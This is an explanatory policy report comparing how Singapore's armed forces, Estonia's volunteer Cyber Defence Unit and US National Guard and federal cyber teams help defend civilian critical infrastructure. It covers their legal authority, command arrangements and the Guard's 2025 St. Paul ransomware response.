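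Sharing of this kind might have helped the Polish heating plant that mistook an attack for a contractors' error. Darren Teo says that attacks by advanced persistent threats have continued since July 2025 but that defenders now detect and handle them more effectively. He runs the agency whose work he is assessing, and he gave no figures. His claim is still plausible, because a group that tries to stay hidden for months leaves many faint traces in different places.

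The October 2026 national strategy extends this approach. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reports that Shanmugam, by then a senior minister, wants the country to act earlier, at national scale and at the speed of its attackers. *Cyber strategy* (Ng, 2026) summarises the plan as hunting down threats and fixing weaknesses before attackers can strike, with the help of AI tools. Teo (2026), in *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo*, summed up a similar approach for specialists in operational technology as "lock down, find first, fix fast". The strategy's aims don't assign the armed forces a new task. MINDEF had already asked its sectoral teams in February to look for intruders before an alarm sounds, but now that this is a national aim, demand for the few people who can do it is likely to rise.

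### On whose authority?

No public source appears to state the legal basis for the sectoral teams. The ministry's fact sheet describes their purpose and membership but cites no law. The official accounts of Operation Cyber Guardian also don't make clear what power allowed soldiers to enter the phone companies' networks. Teo credited the 2020 doctrine with making the cooperation possible, and said agencies had never before used the plan in a real operation. A doctrine can assign roles within the government, but it can't by itself oblige a private company to open its network.

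Section 22 fits the soldiers' work poorly because it covers experts who give technical advice on request. Tay led a team that hunted through networks, which goes well beyond advice. A reservist with suitable qualifications could also count as an expert, as a private individual, but only in the same advisory role.

The Act offers another route for career soldiers. Under section 6, the Commissioner can appoint a public officer from another ministry as an "authorised officer", who can use the full investigative powers of section 20. A career soldier would probably count as a public officer, and MINDEF is another ministry. Neither CSA nor MINDEF has said whether any soldier holds such an appointment.

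Even this route suits an emergency better than a routine search. The powers in section 20 apply only after the Commissioner has received information about a serious threat or incident, and investigators can search a computer only if they have reasonable cause to suspect that the attack affected it. The sectoral teams are supposed to start earlier. Knowing that an advanced group is targeting the energy sector might be enough for CSA to begin an investigation, but the section seems less likely to cover a regular check of a healthy network.

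The operator's consent is therefore the most likely legal basis for both the teams and the 2025 hunt. The phone companies reported the breach themselves and worked with the agencies throughout. A company can generally let anyone it chooses examine its systems, subject to its duties to customers, and soldiers it invites need no statutory power to be there. But a request from the government puts some pressure on a company to agree. IMDA, one of the six agencies, regulates the phone companies, and the government also had its powers under section 20.

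Parliament passed the latest big revision of the Act in 2024. The parts that took effect on 31 October 2025 extended the law to virtual computers, certain systems abroad and infrastructure that an essential service uses but doesn't own. Section 22 stayed as it was. The vote came before Operation Cyber Guardian, so it gives little indication of whether members of parliament would want to regulate the new teams.

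### Practising against AI agents

The armed forces also meet operators every year at the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise, where teams defend replicas of real networks. The first, in November 2022, lasted two days and had over 100 participants from the Digital and Intelligence Service and 16 other organisations, including power companies, the water agency and two phone companies. The defenders trained for three days at a military camp, then defended an office network and working models of a water treatment plant, a water distribution plant and a power grid. A team of soldiers and CSA staff played the attackers and tried to poison the water and cut off the electricity.

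By 2025 the exercise had grown to more than 250 participants, and all eleven critical sectors took part for the first time. MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes simulated attacks on a 5G phone network, the power supply and rail operations. An AI tool suggested routes an attacker might take, and the organisers turned these into scenarios. People from CSA, the military and other agencies still launched the attacks.

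AI played a much larger part in the November 2026 Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise. Defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take control of a simulated computer network within hours, according to Kong (2026), in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*. The defenders also had AI tools to help them prepare for attacks on essential services. CNA's published summary doesn't include the number of participants or how often the agents won.

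Without a result, the exercise is evidence of little more than what Singapore's planners now think they should prepare for. "Capable of taking control" describes the agents' ability on a practice network, which may lack the safeguards and oddities of a working one. Still, the choice of opponent agrees with what officials describe outside the exercise. Like British and American officials, Darren Teo describes familiar methods at greater speed. He said a few people with "many tens of thousands of agents" can now do the work of a whole team.

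The defenders are automating too. MINDEF's test centre has experimented with AI agents for digital forensics, the reconstruction of what happened on a computer from the traces left there. The agents look for anomalies, help with analysis and take over repetitive steps, which leaves people more time to hunt for threats. The ministry is also upgrading the centre into the first phase of a larger digital range, where operators and agencies can rehearse on networks that resemble their own. In November 2026 the Digital and Intelligence Service opened a training command. The head of its development office said training methods have to keep adapting because threats change so much, according to CNA's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026).

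Such tools would have helped in Operation Cyber Guardian, where defenders had to search whole networks for hidden software. But to stop an attack that takes only hours, the hunters or their automated tools would have to be inside the network already, with permission to act. People at an exercise also know roughly when the attack will come and have every specialist present, whereas the phone companies had to notice the intruders on their own before anyone could call in the soldiers.

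## How do Estonia's volunteer cyber defenders work?

Estonia uses volunteers for work similar to what Singapore assigns to career soldiers and to reservists who have a legal duty to serve. Its Cyber Defence Unit consists of computer specialists, along with some lawyers and teachers, who train in their spare time. The unit belongs to the Defence League, a state-backed military volunteer body. When a network is under attack, the volunteers step in only if a civilian authority asks, and they can decline.

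### From the 2007 attacks to a volunteer unit

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of banks, newspapers and government bodies with traffic to keep the public from using them. Estonian politicians blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Unlike the intruders in Poland and Singapore, these attackers mostly tried to overload systems from outside. The defenders' main task was therefore to filter traffic, which banks, phone companies and officials had to do together.

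Many of the volunteers had worked together before the 2007 cyberattacks. *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013) traces their cooperation to 1996, when banks began to work jointly on secure online banking. In 2006, Estonia set up a national computer incident response team, and the largest phone companies and banks signed a security agreement with the economics ministry. Estonian experts generally saw this cooperation as a major reason why the country coped with the attacks.

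In September 2007 Ülo Jaaksoo, who ran the software company Cybernetica, proposed a cyber version of the Defence League, and the defence minister welcomed the idea. An informal network developed inside the League, volunteers formed the first cells in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009, and the government formally established the unit in January 2011.

The Estonian Defence League suited the volunteer cyber defenders because Estonians had founded it, in November 1918, as an armed volunteer force. It had 42,000 members by 1940, when the Soviet occupation ended it, and Estonians restored it in 1990. It now has about 18,000 members, or more than 30,000 with its affiliated bodies, according to its *Defence League General info*. Estonia also uses volunteers in other parts of its security sector, and *Volunteers in Estonia´s Security Sector* (Loik, 2020) compares its practice with that of seven countries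 that depend heavily on volunteers, including Finland and Switzerland.

Much of what outsiders know about the unit's design comes from a study by Kaska and her co-authors, who worked at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Estonia's defence ministry requested the study to help other countries set up similar units, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

### Who can join

*The Estonian Defence League Act* (2013), as amended up to February 2026, requires active members of the League to be Estonian citizens aged at least 18. It excludes people with a record of the most serious intentional crimes, people dismissed from the civil service for misconduct in the past year, and anyone who took part in political persecution of Estonians. Since July 2024 the League has also had to reject anyone who has cooperated with a foreign intelligence service.

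The cyber unit also requires its members to have knowledge or experience relevant to information security, which can include law, policy or teaching. In 2013 a candidate needed two members to vouch for them and had to pass a background check. The unit's commander then decided whether to admit them, and new members swore an oath of loyalty. The government has since replaced the League's general admission rules, so some of these details may have changed.

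Kaska and colleagues also complained that the League's health requirements could needlessly keep out cyber experts. Parliament has since reduced the paperwork, and a valid driving licence now counts as proof of the medical examination that members need for most duties.

The citizenship rule is harder to get around. A foreigner can become a supporting member, but the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, has not allowed the League to use supporting members when an authority asks for help with cyber security. A foreign engineer at an Estonian phone company therefore could not join the volunteers defending it, however well they knew the equipment.

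### Command, pay and liability

A career soldier commands the unit and answers to the commander of the League, who is subordinate to the commander of the Defence Forces, Estonia's regular military. According to the 2013 study, the commander of the Defence Forces directly controls only the League's military training in peacetime, but would command both organisations in a war.

The unit used to be separate from the Estonian Defence League's county districts. It became a district itself in July 2024, and its organisation now matches theirs, according to the defence ministry's explanatory memorandum (Kaitseministeerium's *Vabariigi Valitsuse 10. oktoobri 2013. a määruse nr 151 „Kaitseliidu kodukord“ muutmine* (2024)). The League calls it "extraterritorial" because it covers no particular county.

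Under the Act, members can refuse to start a duty if they have a good reason, and the League cannot punish them for it. However, the person who assigned the duty decides whether to release them. Once they have started, they must obey lawful orders until that person considers the job done. They do not have to carry out an order that is illegal or that requires skills they lack.

Members normally receive no pay, though the League may refund their expenses. If the unit's leader requests it in writing, a member can take up to 30 days of unpaid leave a year, up from ten in 2013. The League may compensate them for that leave at a rate based on the national average wage. An experienced security specialist probably earns much more than that, so a volunteer whose employer stops paying them could lose income during a long call-out.

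Liability rules protect volunteers only in part. A member who damages the League through carelessness owes it at most six months of average national pay, while one who does so on purpose owes the full amount. The cap applies only to what members owe the League, so it doesn't settle who pays if a volunteer's mistake stops an operator's turbine. Kaska and her co-authors listed possible harm by volunteers to third parties among the open questions.

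### How an authority asks for help

The League may help in "ensuring cyber security under the direction of a competent authority". It is called out on request, and the Act leaves the procedure to the government. Kaska and colleagues describe a draft regulation from 2013. The Act's official text in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, now links to regulations published in 2014 and 2017, so the final procedure may differ.

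Under the draft, the authority responsible for cyber security or internal security would send the commander of the League a request, normally in writing, giving the purpose, likely tasks and expected duration. The authority could ask only if it was unable to do the work in time and had no other means. The commander would weigh the urgency of the threat against the cost, the effect on the League's other work and the availability of suitable members. The volunteers would work under a leader from the League, who would take direction from an official of the requesting authority.

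A private operator could not request the volunteers' help directly. It would have to ask the Information System Authority (RIA), Estonia's civilian cyber agency, or another authorised body, which would first check whether it could handle the problem itself. This keeps a military body from answering directly to a company, but adds a step during an attack.

The Riigikogu has strengthened the volunteers' legal position. Since July 2024, when an authority invites the League to help, the League has that authority's powers as far as the task requires. Volunteers working for RIA can therefore use RIA's powers. In Singapore, by contrast, a conscript whom the cybersecurity commissioner appoints as a technical expert can only give advice.

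The 2013 draft allowed "active" measures, such as testing systems for weaknesses and reducing threats, but did not describe striking back at an attacker's servers. The unit also had internal checks to stop members from taking part in offensive operations.

Calling on the League in larger emergencies used to take longer. In 2013 the interior minister had to consult the defence minister and propose using the League, the government had to decide, and the president had to approve. The League could then serve for at most 30 days.

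A new law on crises and national defence took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the Reform Party politician Mati Raidma (2026, *Kriisiolukorra ja riigikaitse seadus*). A Riigikogu draft of the law allowed the government to declare a crisis only if the responsible body could not cope in time without government coordination, the situation required special command arrangements or limits on people's rights, and the response needed more staff and supplies than usual. An infected company network would rarely meet these conditions. The League Act, in the version in force earlier in 2026, let RIA ask for cyber help without a declared crisis.

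### RIA and the regular armed forces

RIA coordinates the response to incidents in Estonian networks and supervises the security of critical information systems. The volunteers help only when RIA or another authorised body decides it needs them.

The Defence Forces have a Cyber Command, founded in 2018, which runs and protects military networks and includes conscripts. Its commanders can order their people to report for duty, while the League largely has to persuade its members. As of 2022, the Defence Forces could take part in civilian tasks such as rescue work and policing only if the responsible authority could not do them in time and had no other means (Riigi Teataja's *Estonian Defence Forces Organisation Act*). The draft rules for the volunteers set the same condition.

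The people who run these bodies also meet regularly. In 2021 the government's cyber security council had 21 member bodies, including RIA, the League and the Defence Forces, according to the council's rules in Riigi Teataja's *Vabariigi Valitsuse julgeolekukomisjoni põhimäärus*. The League can also agree to help the Defence Forces with military defence, so the same volunteers could help a civilian agency one month and the armed forces the next.

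The volunteers' legal status would matter in a war. Kaska and colleagues insist that the unit is not military and that its members are not soldiers, even though they may wear uniforms and carry arms. International law can still treat members of such a volunteer corps as combatants if they have a responsible commander, wear a recognisable emblem, carry arms openly and respect the laws of war. An enemy may attack combatants, but may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war and must treat them as prisoners of war if it captures them. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting may also be attacked but lacks these protections. A volunteer who defends a network from home in ordinary clothes could have trouble showing which rules apply.

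### What the volunteers have done

In the unit's early years, according to the 2013 study, members helped to install the national electronic voting system and test its security. Together with the national response team, they supplied schools with a tool that screened computers for malicious software. They gave eight seminars for government institutions in 2011 and 2012, and held or planned another four in 2013. They also took part in the Defence Forces' annual Spring Storm exercise.

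Another regular event is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs every year. National teams defend simulated networks while another team attacks them. The exercise gives volunteers practice against a live opponent, which few of them would get in their day jobs. Its results are less useful for judging the unit's own strength, because national teams commonly combine people from armed forces, government agencies and companies.

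The list consists entirely of training, advice and prevention. It includes no call-outs to fight a live attack, and the government had not yet adopted the regulation for them when the study appeared. The list also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by more than eight years, so it does not show how much the volunteers have done in real incidents since 2022.

The volunteers' preventive work may be valuable because the AI-assisted attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders had neglected. A volunteer who finds a waterworks' exposed login page before attackers do could do more good than a whole team that arrives after a break-in. Kaska and her co-authors argue that preventive work belongs to the League's core task of protecting residents, which would mean that the volunteers can do it without waiting for a request from RIA.

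### Day jobs, small numbers and trust

The unit recruits people with demanding jobs, some of them at the companies and public bodies that an attacker would target. Kaska and colleagues concluded that Estonia could not fully rely on them in a crisis, because a major attack would probably give them urgent work at their own employers. The law treats the volunteers as extra help, but an authority could ask for them only when nobody else could do the job, so if they were unavailable, it might not get done.

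The study suggests that the state could sign agreements with the employers of key members. But an employer would want an exception for unforeseeable crises, when the state would most need the volunteer. The study therefore suggests that it might be sensible to give members and employers firmer legal guarantees during crises. Parliament has since tripled the unpaid leave, but leave is of little use to a bank's security chief while the bank is under attack. A civilian reserve drawn from the same companies would have the same problem.

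A volunteer who stays at work in a bank is still defending part of Estonia's infrastructure, with better training and more contacts than before joining the unit. According to the paper, these informal contacts are a large part of the unit's value. But they help most where an operator already employs a specialist. A small waterworks without one depends on volunteers who are free to come, and in a widespread attack there may be very few.

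It is hard to tell how few volunteers there are, because in 2013 the League did not publish the unit's membership separately. The unit described itself as a core of professionals rather than a mass organisation. A war would reduce the number further, since volunteers with wartime posts in the Defence Forces would have to take them up on mobilisation.

Operators also have to trust the people they let into their networks. In 2013 neither the Act nor the draft regulation required volunteers to keep an operator's business secrets, and the Penal Code punished disclosure only if the person was seeking commercial gain or meant to cause harm. The Act's list of members' duties still doesn't mention business secrets. A phone company might therefore give a competitor's employee access to its network, as it might with Singapore's reservists. A confidentiality agreement would help, but there may be no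 time to negotiate one during an attack. Clearance for state secrets could take three months or longer, so the study recommended that enough members obtain it in advance.

Personal ties partly make up for this. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, and its security specialists have often trained together or vouched for one another, so an operator may well know the volunteer who turns up. This probably wouldn't work in a much larger country, where the operator would need contracts and formal vetting to get the same assurance. Estonia's network of banks, phone companies and officials also existed before the unit did, so a government that copied only the legal structure would have to build those relationships from nothing.

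Latvia, Estonia's southern neighbour, has had a volunteer cyber unit in its National Guard since 2014. The National Guard is part of the Latvian armed forces, whereas Estonia's Defence League is legally separate from the Estonian armed forces, so Latvia's volunteers are closer to the regular military. They still face the same conflict with their civilian jobs, because Latvia is also looking for people who already work for its phone companies, banks and ministries.

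## What may US forces do on private networks at home?

A member of the US National Guard may serve under a governor one month and the president the next, and what they may do on a company's network changes with the commander. Estonia's volunteers, by contrast, serve under a single law, whoever asks for their help. US federal troops, including those of Cyber Command, face tighter rules at home. Under either commander, troops almost always need the network operator's consent.

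### Where the division of labour comes from

In the usual American arrangement, CISA helps the victim, the FBI investigates and the armed forces support them. This arrangement comes from the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, known as PPD-41, which Barack Obama signed on 26 July 2016. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan*, the FBI leads "threat response" (the investigation), the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, leads "asset response" (help for victims), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence, so the armed forces lead none of the three.

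The most elaborate response arrangements are for "significant" incidents. FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive (PPD) 41* defines these as incidents likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, liberties, health or safety. The lead agencies then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which other departments can join if the incident calls for it. An attack on one town's computers might well fall short of this definition, so its mayor can't count on the agencies forming a group.

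The FBI and CISA would keep their roles even in the most serious attack, as Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. CISA's 2024 draft of a new response plan grades incidents from white (level zero) to black (level five), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. In late November 2026 the new plan was still a draft, and the 2016 version remained the current framework.

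No policy the government published in 2026 appears to have replaced PPD-41. The White House's March strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), mentions neither the directive nor the National Guard. The administration promises to hunt constantly for intruders on federal networks. For infrastructure that others run, it promises to harden systems, keep attackers out and recover quickly, but it doesn't mention sending anyone in to hunt. The promised action plan had not appeared when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the strategy five days after its release.

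Practice has moved further than the formal rules. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations and AI companies. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has no visible part in it. A week earlier Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the NSA and military cyber forces would guard election systems during the November midterms. Military specialists have routinely helped with this since 2017, when the government designated election equipment as critical infrastructure, so Hegseth's memo made an existing role more prominent. *Hegseth says national security, military cyber forces will guard U.S. election systems* (MPR News, 2026) notes that the memo followed deep cuts at CISA, the civilian agency responsible for the same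 work.

The president could rewrite PPD-41 without anyone else's approval. CISA's power to help operators who request it also rests on the Homeland Security Act, which only Congress can change. An administration can still choose not to use that power, and operators then have to seek help elsewhere.

### One soldier, three legal positions

The National Guard has about 3,900 cyber specialists in 59 units across nearly 40 states, according to *Continued National Guard Integration in the Total Cyber Mission & Training* (2025), a fact sheet from NGAUS, the association that lobbies for the Guard. All of them belong to the Army or the Air Force, the only services with Guard components. A law journal article, *Cyberspace Multiplier*, distinguishes three legal statuses in which they can serve.

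| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Governor | Governor | President |
| Who pays | State | Federal government | Federal government |
| Typical cyber work | Helping a city or state agency after an attack | Training, and some missions that Washington agrees to fund | Serving with Cyber Command |
| Main limits | State law and the state's budget | Federal rules on training and spending | Posse Comitatus Act and Pentagon approval |

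On state active duty, a Guard member works for the state, as in flood relief. The governor needs no federal permission, but state law determines what Guard members may do and how far they are protected from lawsuits, so both vary by state. These call-outs are usually short, but Maryland set up a standing task force in 2024. Its Guard members serve on state active duty and include threat hunters and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in (the U.S. Army's *Maryland Guard cyber teams builds momentum in protecting statewide networks* describes their work).

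Title 32 is the part of federal law that covers the Guard's regular training, usually a weekend a month and two weeks a year. Under it, the governor commands the Guard and the federal government pays. Using Title 32 for an operation takes the defense secretary's approval, so a governor can't simply choose this status to save the state money. A separate law lets units help public bodies as part of their training if the body asks, the work suits the soldiers' military skills and no company could reasonably do it. A Guard team might test a county's defences on these terms without anyone declaring an emergency.

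Under Title 10, a Guard member temporarily becomes an ordinary federal soldier, and the governor can no longer call on that person. Guard teams have served this way for years. When General Joseph Lengyel led the Guard in the late 2010s, the National Guard reported that the Air Guard always had two cyber protection teams on duty for Cyber Command and the Army Guard had one.

### Is cleaning a network law enforcement?

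The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 prohibits using the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce civilian law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts have generally understood the ban to cover activities such as search, seizure and arrest, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Posse Comitatus Act applies to active-duty troops, federal reservists on duty and National Guard members under Title 10. It doesn't apply to Guard members under a governor's command, even when the federal government pays them. It also doesn't name the Coast Guard, an armed force with its own police powers and cyber teams that help ports and shipping companies.

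Removing an intruder's software at the owner's invitation is hard to describe as law enforcement. The troops arrest no one and give civilians no orders, and their work resembles that of a hired security firm. In older cases about troops helping the police, judges asked whether soldiers took a direct part in enforcement, pervaded it, or subjected civilians to military orders or prohibitions. A team that restores a waterworks' servers at its request clearly does none of these things. No court appears to have decided the question for a computer network, so this is an argument by analogy, though a good one.

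The same technical work can become law enforcement when its purpose or legal basis changes. In December 2023 the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned American routers that Volt Typhoon had hijacked. The owners had not agreed beforehand, but the FBI was executing a search warrant. Federal soldiers who did the same would violate the Posse Comitatus Act. A Title 10 team could also violate it by copying a company's disks mainly to help prosecutors identify a suspect.

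In practice the FBI can collect the evidence while the soldiers concentrate on repair. Congress has also authorised some indirect help, such as lending equipment to the police, training them and advising them. Repair and evidence collection overlap, however, because the logs that show how an attacker got in are also evidence of a crime. A joint team needs to settle who copies what before it begins.

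### How the Pentagon approves help

Federal troops work under a policy called Defense Support of Civil Authorities, which also governs military help after hurricanes. The main rules are in Defense Department Directive 3025.18. A civilian agency sends a request for assistance and names the law that allows it. After a disaster, this is often the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief statute. In other situations, an agency can use the Economy Act, under which one federal body pays another for a service (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

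Pentagon officials then judge the request on six points: whether it is legal, whether it could involve lethal force, the risk to the troops, who pays, whether the task is appropriate for the military, and how it would affect the forces' readiness for other missions. Lethal force is rarely an issue in cyber support, but readiness can matter a great deal in a crisis, when Cyber Command needs its specialists for its own missions. The defense secretary makes the decision in principle but has delegated some approvals to the commanders of Northern Command, which covers the continental United States, and Indo-Pacific Command.

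Immediate response authority is an exception for emergencies. It lets a commander or responsible Pentagon official act without waiting for approval if a civilian authority asks for help, conditions are "imminently serious" and there is no time to consult superiors. The help must be meant to save lives, prevent human suffering or limit great damage to property. The commander must notify superiors at once, reassess the need within 72 hours and not give orders to civilians. The commander should not delay help because the requester cannot pay.

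A poisoned water supply would probably qualify for the exception, while the theft of customer records would not. The exception is less useful for defending networks than for responding to floods, because any base has trucks and people to carry sandbags, but few have a threat-hunting team that the local commander controls. Cyber Command controls most of those teams.

It was also once unclear who would command these forces. In 2016 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon's guidance on helping civilians did not clearly define roles and responsibilities in a cyber incident. The department agreed to issue or update its guidance.

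### Cyber Command at home and abroad

Cyber Command has the most freedom to act outside the United States. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to act in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organisations as well as hostile states. The command also sends teams to hunt for intruders on allied governments' networks when those governments invite it.

At home, the US military protects the Defense Department's own networks. To work on anyone else's, it needs a request through the channels described above, approval from the defence secretary or a delegate, and the network operator's consent. Consent matters because federal law makes it a crime to access a computer or intercept communications without authority, and the Constitution restricts government searches. The election memo of September 2026 directed defence intelligence officials to mobilise their resources, but it didn't remove the consent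 requirement. States and counties run American elections, and a memo to Pentagon staff can't authorise access to their servers.

A president who wanted to override an operator would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how far this extends to the internet. The Insurrection Act, the best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, permits the use of troops to enforce federal law in some circumstances. Using it against a network intrusion would stretch a law that Congress wrote for riots and rebellions.

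Under these limits, Cyber Command may be able to watch an attacker's server abroad but have no right to look at the American network that the server is controlling. It can warn the FBI or CISA, which can tell the network's operator, who can then ask for help or decline it.

Private companies now have a part in the work abroad as well. In March the Congressional Research Service read the new strategy as suggesting that companies would take on malicious actors "directly and independently", and asked who would vet them and approve their targets. The president's August memorandum on international cybercrime partly answers this. *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026) reports that the companies are "vetted" and work under the direction and oversight of the federal government. The memorandum concerns criminals abroad and gives neither soldiers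 nor companies a new right to enter an American operator's network.

### A small city asks for help

Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, locks the computers of a city of 20,000 people, including some that its waterworks uses to monitor pumps. Procedures differ between states, but a request for help would probably go as follows.

The city's IT manager reports the attack to the FBI and CISA. The mayor may declare a local emergency. The city then sends the state's emergency management agency a written request for resources, usually through the county, describing what has failed, what help the city needs and what it has already tried.

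The state agency checks whether its own security staff or a contractor could do the job. If they can't, it recommends using the Guard, and the governor signs an order that places members on state active duty. In some states this requires a declaration of emergency. The adjutant general, the officer who runs the state's Guard, chooses a team and issues a mission order that sets out the team's task, limits and end date. None of this requires federal approval, although the state may need permission to use federally owned laptops and software, and may have to pay for them.

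Before the soldiers log in, the operator signs an agreement listing the systems they may enter, what they may copy, who may see the copies and who pays for any damage. A city that owns its waterworks can sign for them. If a company runs the plant under contract, the company's consent may be necessary too, and a mayor's emergency declaration is a poor substitute for that consent.

If the state team is not enough, a governor can borrow another state's Guard under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a mutual-aid agreement among the states. Both states then sign a form that sets the task and the cost. The governor can also ask the defense secretary in writing for Title 32 funding.

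Federal troops are called in last. The state asks CISA for help, and if CISA can't meet the need, it sends the Pentagon a request for assistance. After the defense secretary or a delegate approves the request, the Joint Staff issues an order, Cyber Command or another command names a team, and the operator signs a second agreement. If soldiers under the governor's command are still at work, the governor and the president can agree on a dual-status commander, one officer who leads both groups through separate chains of command.

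The state route thus requires at least three key documents: the city's request, the governor's order and the operator's agreement. The federal route adds a request from a civilian agency and a decision at the Pentagon, both reviewed by lawyers. If all goes well, the city notices little difference, since either way a few people in uniform work with its IT manager. But soldiers on the federal route are bound by the Posse Comitatus Act, and the governor can't keep them if the federal government decides to send them elsewhere.

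### Should the Guard do more?

Congress has mostly responded by ordering studies. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, the yearly law that sets military policy, ordered two relevant ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Neither gives soldiers any new right on private networks. Section 1543 covers ways to make attacks on infrastructure that the military depends on more costly and less attractive, and Section 1544 covers how to organise, train and prepare the Guard and the federal reserves for cyber work.

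The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks. In early November industry groups were still trying to add an unrelated measure to the bill, the renewal of the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap extends that protection only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and others want it to last until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. If it lapses, an operator's lawyers will have one more reason to advise against telling anyone about a suspicious login, and military units that are called out on request can't help unless someone tells them about the problem.

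The National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS) wants a quicker, more predictable way to move Guard members from Title 32 to Title 10. Its *Cyber One Pager* (2026) argues that the present system keeps them from getting essential equipment and training and from joining national operations quickly enough. NGAUS says its proposal would preserve governors' authority.

A recent study suggests that part of the problem is uncertainty about rules that already allow a good deal. David Schroeder of the University of Wisconsin found few laws or policies that stop Guard members from supporting the Pentagon's cyber missions, and concluded that they could do some defensive work for the nation while still under Title 32 (GovCIO Media & Research's *Study Highlights Untapped Potential of National Guard in Cyber Missions* reports the findings). He also sees state-led response to attacks on local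 infrastructure as a near-term use for these teams. Many members work in cybersecurity as civilians, which keeps their skills current without the military paying for it.

Some governors complain that the Pentagon's readiness orders already pull the Guard towards federal work and away from local emergencies, according to *Congress Eyes New Cyber and Communications Powers for the National Guard* (2025). Homeland Security considers itself the main protector of the country's infrastructure, while the Pentagon sees the Guard as a way to extend defence across the states. The National Guard Bureau, which links the states' forces to the Pentagon, is caught between them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that local leaders say they can't afford the infrastructure work the White House has been passing to the states. The March strategy described the states' role as "a complement to—not a substitute for" the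 national effort.

Both sides are arguing over the same 4,000 or so people. A faster path to Title 10 would mainly benefit Cyber Command, and in a national crisis it would take specialists from the states just as cities began asking for help. Washington can already mobilise Guard units without a governor's agreement in a war or national emergency, so a promise to preserve governors' authority protects them best at other times. Clearer rules for Title 32 seem the better option, because the soldiers would stay under the governor while they train on federal missions. If Schroeder is right that the law already permits this, much of the work would fall to the Pentagon's lawyers rather than to Congress.

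## What have National Guard cyber teams done in real incidents?

Schroeder recommends state-led response to attacks on local infrastructure as a near-term use of Guard teams, and this already happens on a small scale. Guard specialists under the governor's command have helped local governments after ransomware attacks, and the officials they helped have praised them. But when attackers hit water systems in at least a dozen states in July 2026, local crews and civilian agencies responded, and no Guard team appears to have gone to any of the utilities.

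### St. Paul, July 2025

On 25 July 2025 security software flagged odd activity on a backup server at the regional water utility in St. Paul, Minnesota. Staff disabled the accounts involved and isolated the servers. On 26 July the city hired Moxfive, a private breach-response company, and on 27 July it cut off remote access for most employees. On 28 July the attackers tried to encrypt the city's virtual servers, and the city shut down its whole network. This chronology comes from the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), documents that the mayor's office gave state legislators a month later.

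On 29 July 2025, St. Paul's mayor, Melvin Carter, declared an emergency over a cyberattack, and Governor Tim Walz ordered in the Minnesota National Guard. The city had told the Guard's cyber unit a day or two before the formal request that it might need help, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025). Walz's office said the attack had "exceeded the city's response capacity", according to CBS News' *Gov. Walz activates Minnesota National Guard to aid St. Paul after cyberattack*. The team arrived within a few hours with 13 members, and 34 had taken part by the time the 17-day mission ended on 14 August. Minnesota set up the unit in 2017 and had never before sent it to a cyberattack in the state.

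On 1 August city staff and Guard members began installing monitoring software on the city's devices, and five days later they had covered 81 percent of them. The Guard also worked with state and county agencies to give police and fire vehicles a backup link to the dispatch system. Its largest job came on 10–12 August, when more than 3,000 employees went to an auditorium to prove who they were, reset their passwords and have their devices scanned. Guard members helped plan and run the event and also tightened the security settings on the city's Microsoft systems.

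Others did most of the investigative work. Moxfive led the forensic investigation, advised on containment and rebuilding, and guided the rollout of the software that Guard members were installing. The FBI ran the criminal investigation and did its own forensic analysis. Carter mentioned experts from two private companies at the time, according to MPR News' *Minnesota National Guard assists city of St. Paul after cyberattack* (2025). Outside partners who wanted proof that the city's email was safe again received a statement signed by the contractor.

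The Guard's main contribution was therefore extra trained people. Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) quotes Jaime Wascalus, the city's chief information officer, who praised the city's own staff but said "we don't have enough of them". Resetting 3,000 passwords was part of evicting the intruder, who could have come back using any password that still worked. A contractor or staff on loan from other cities could also have done much of this work, though perhaps not within hours of a request.

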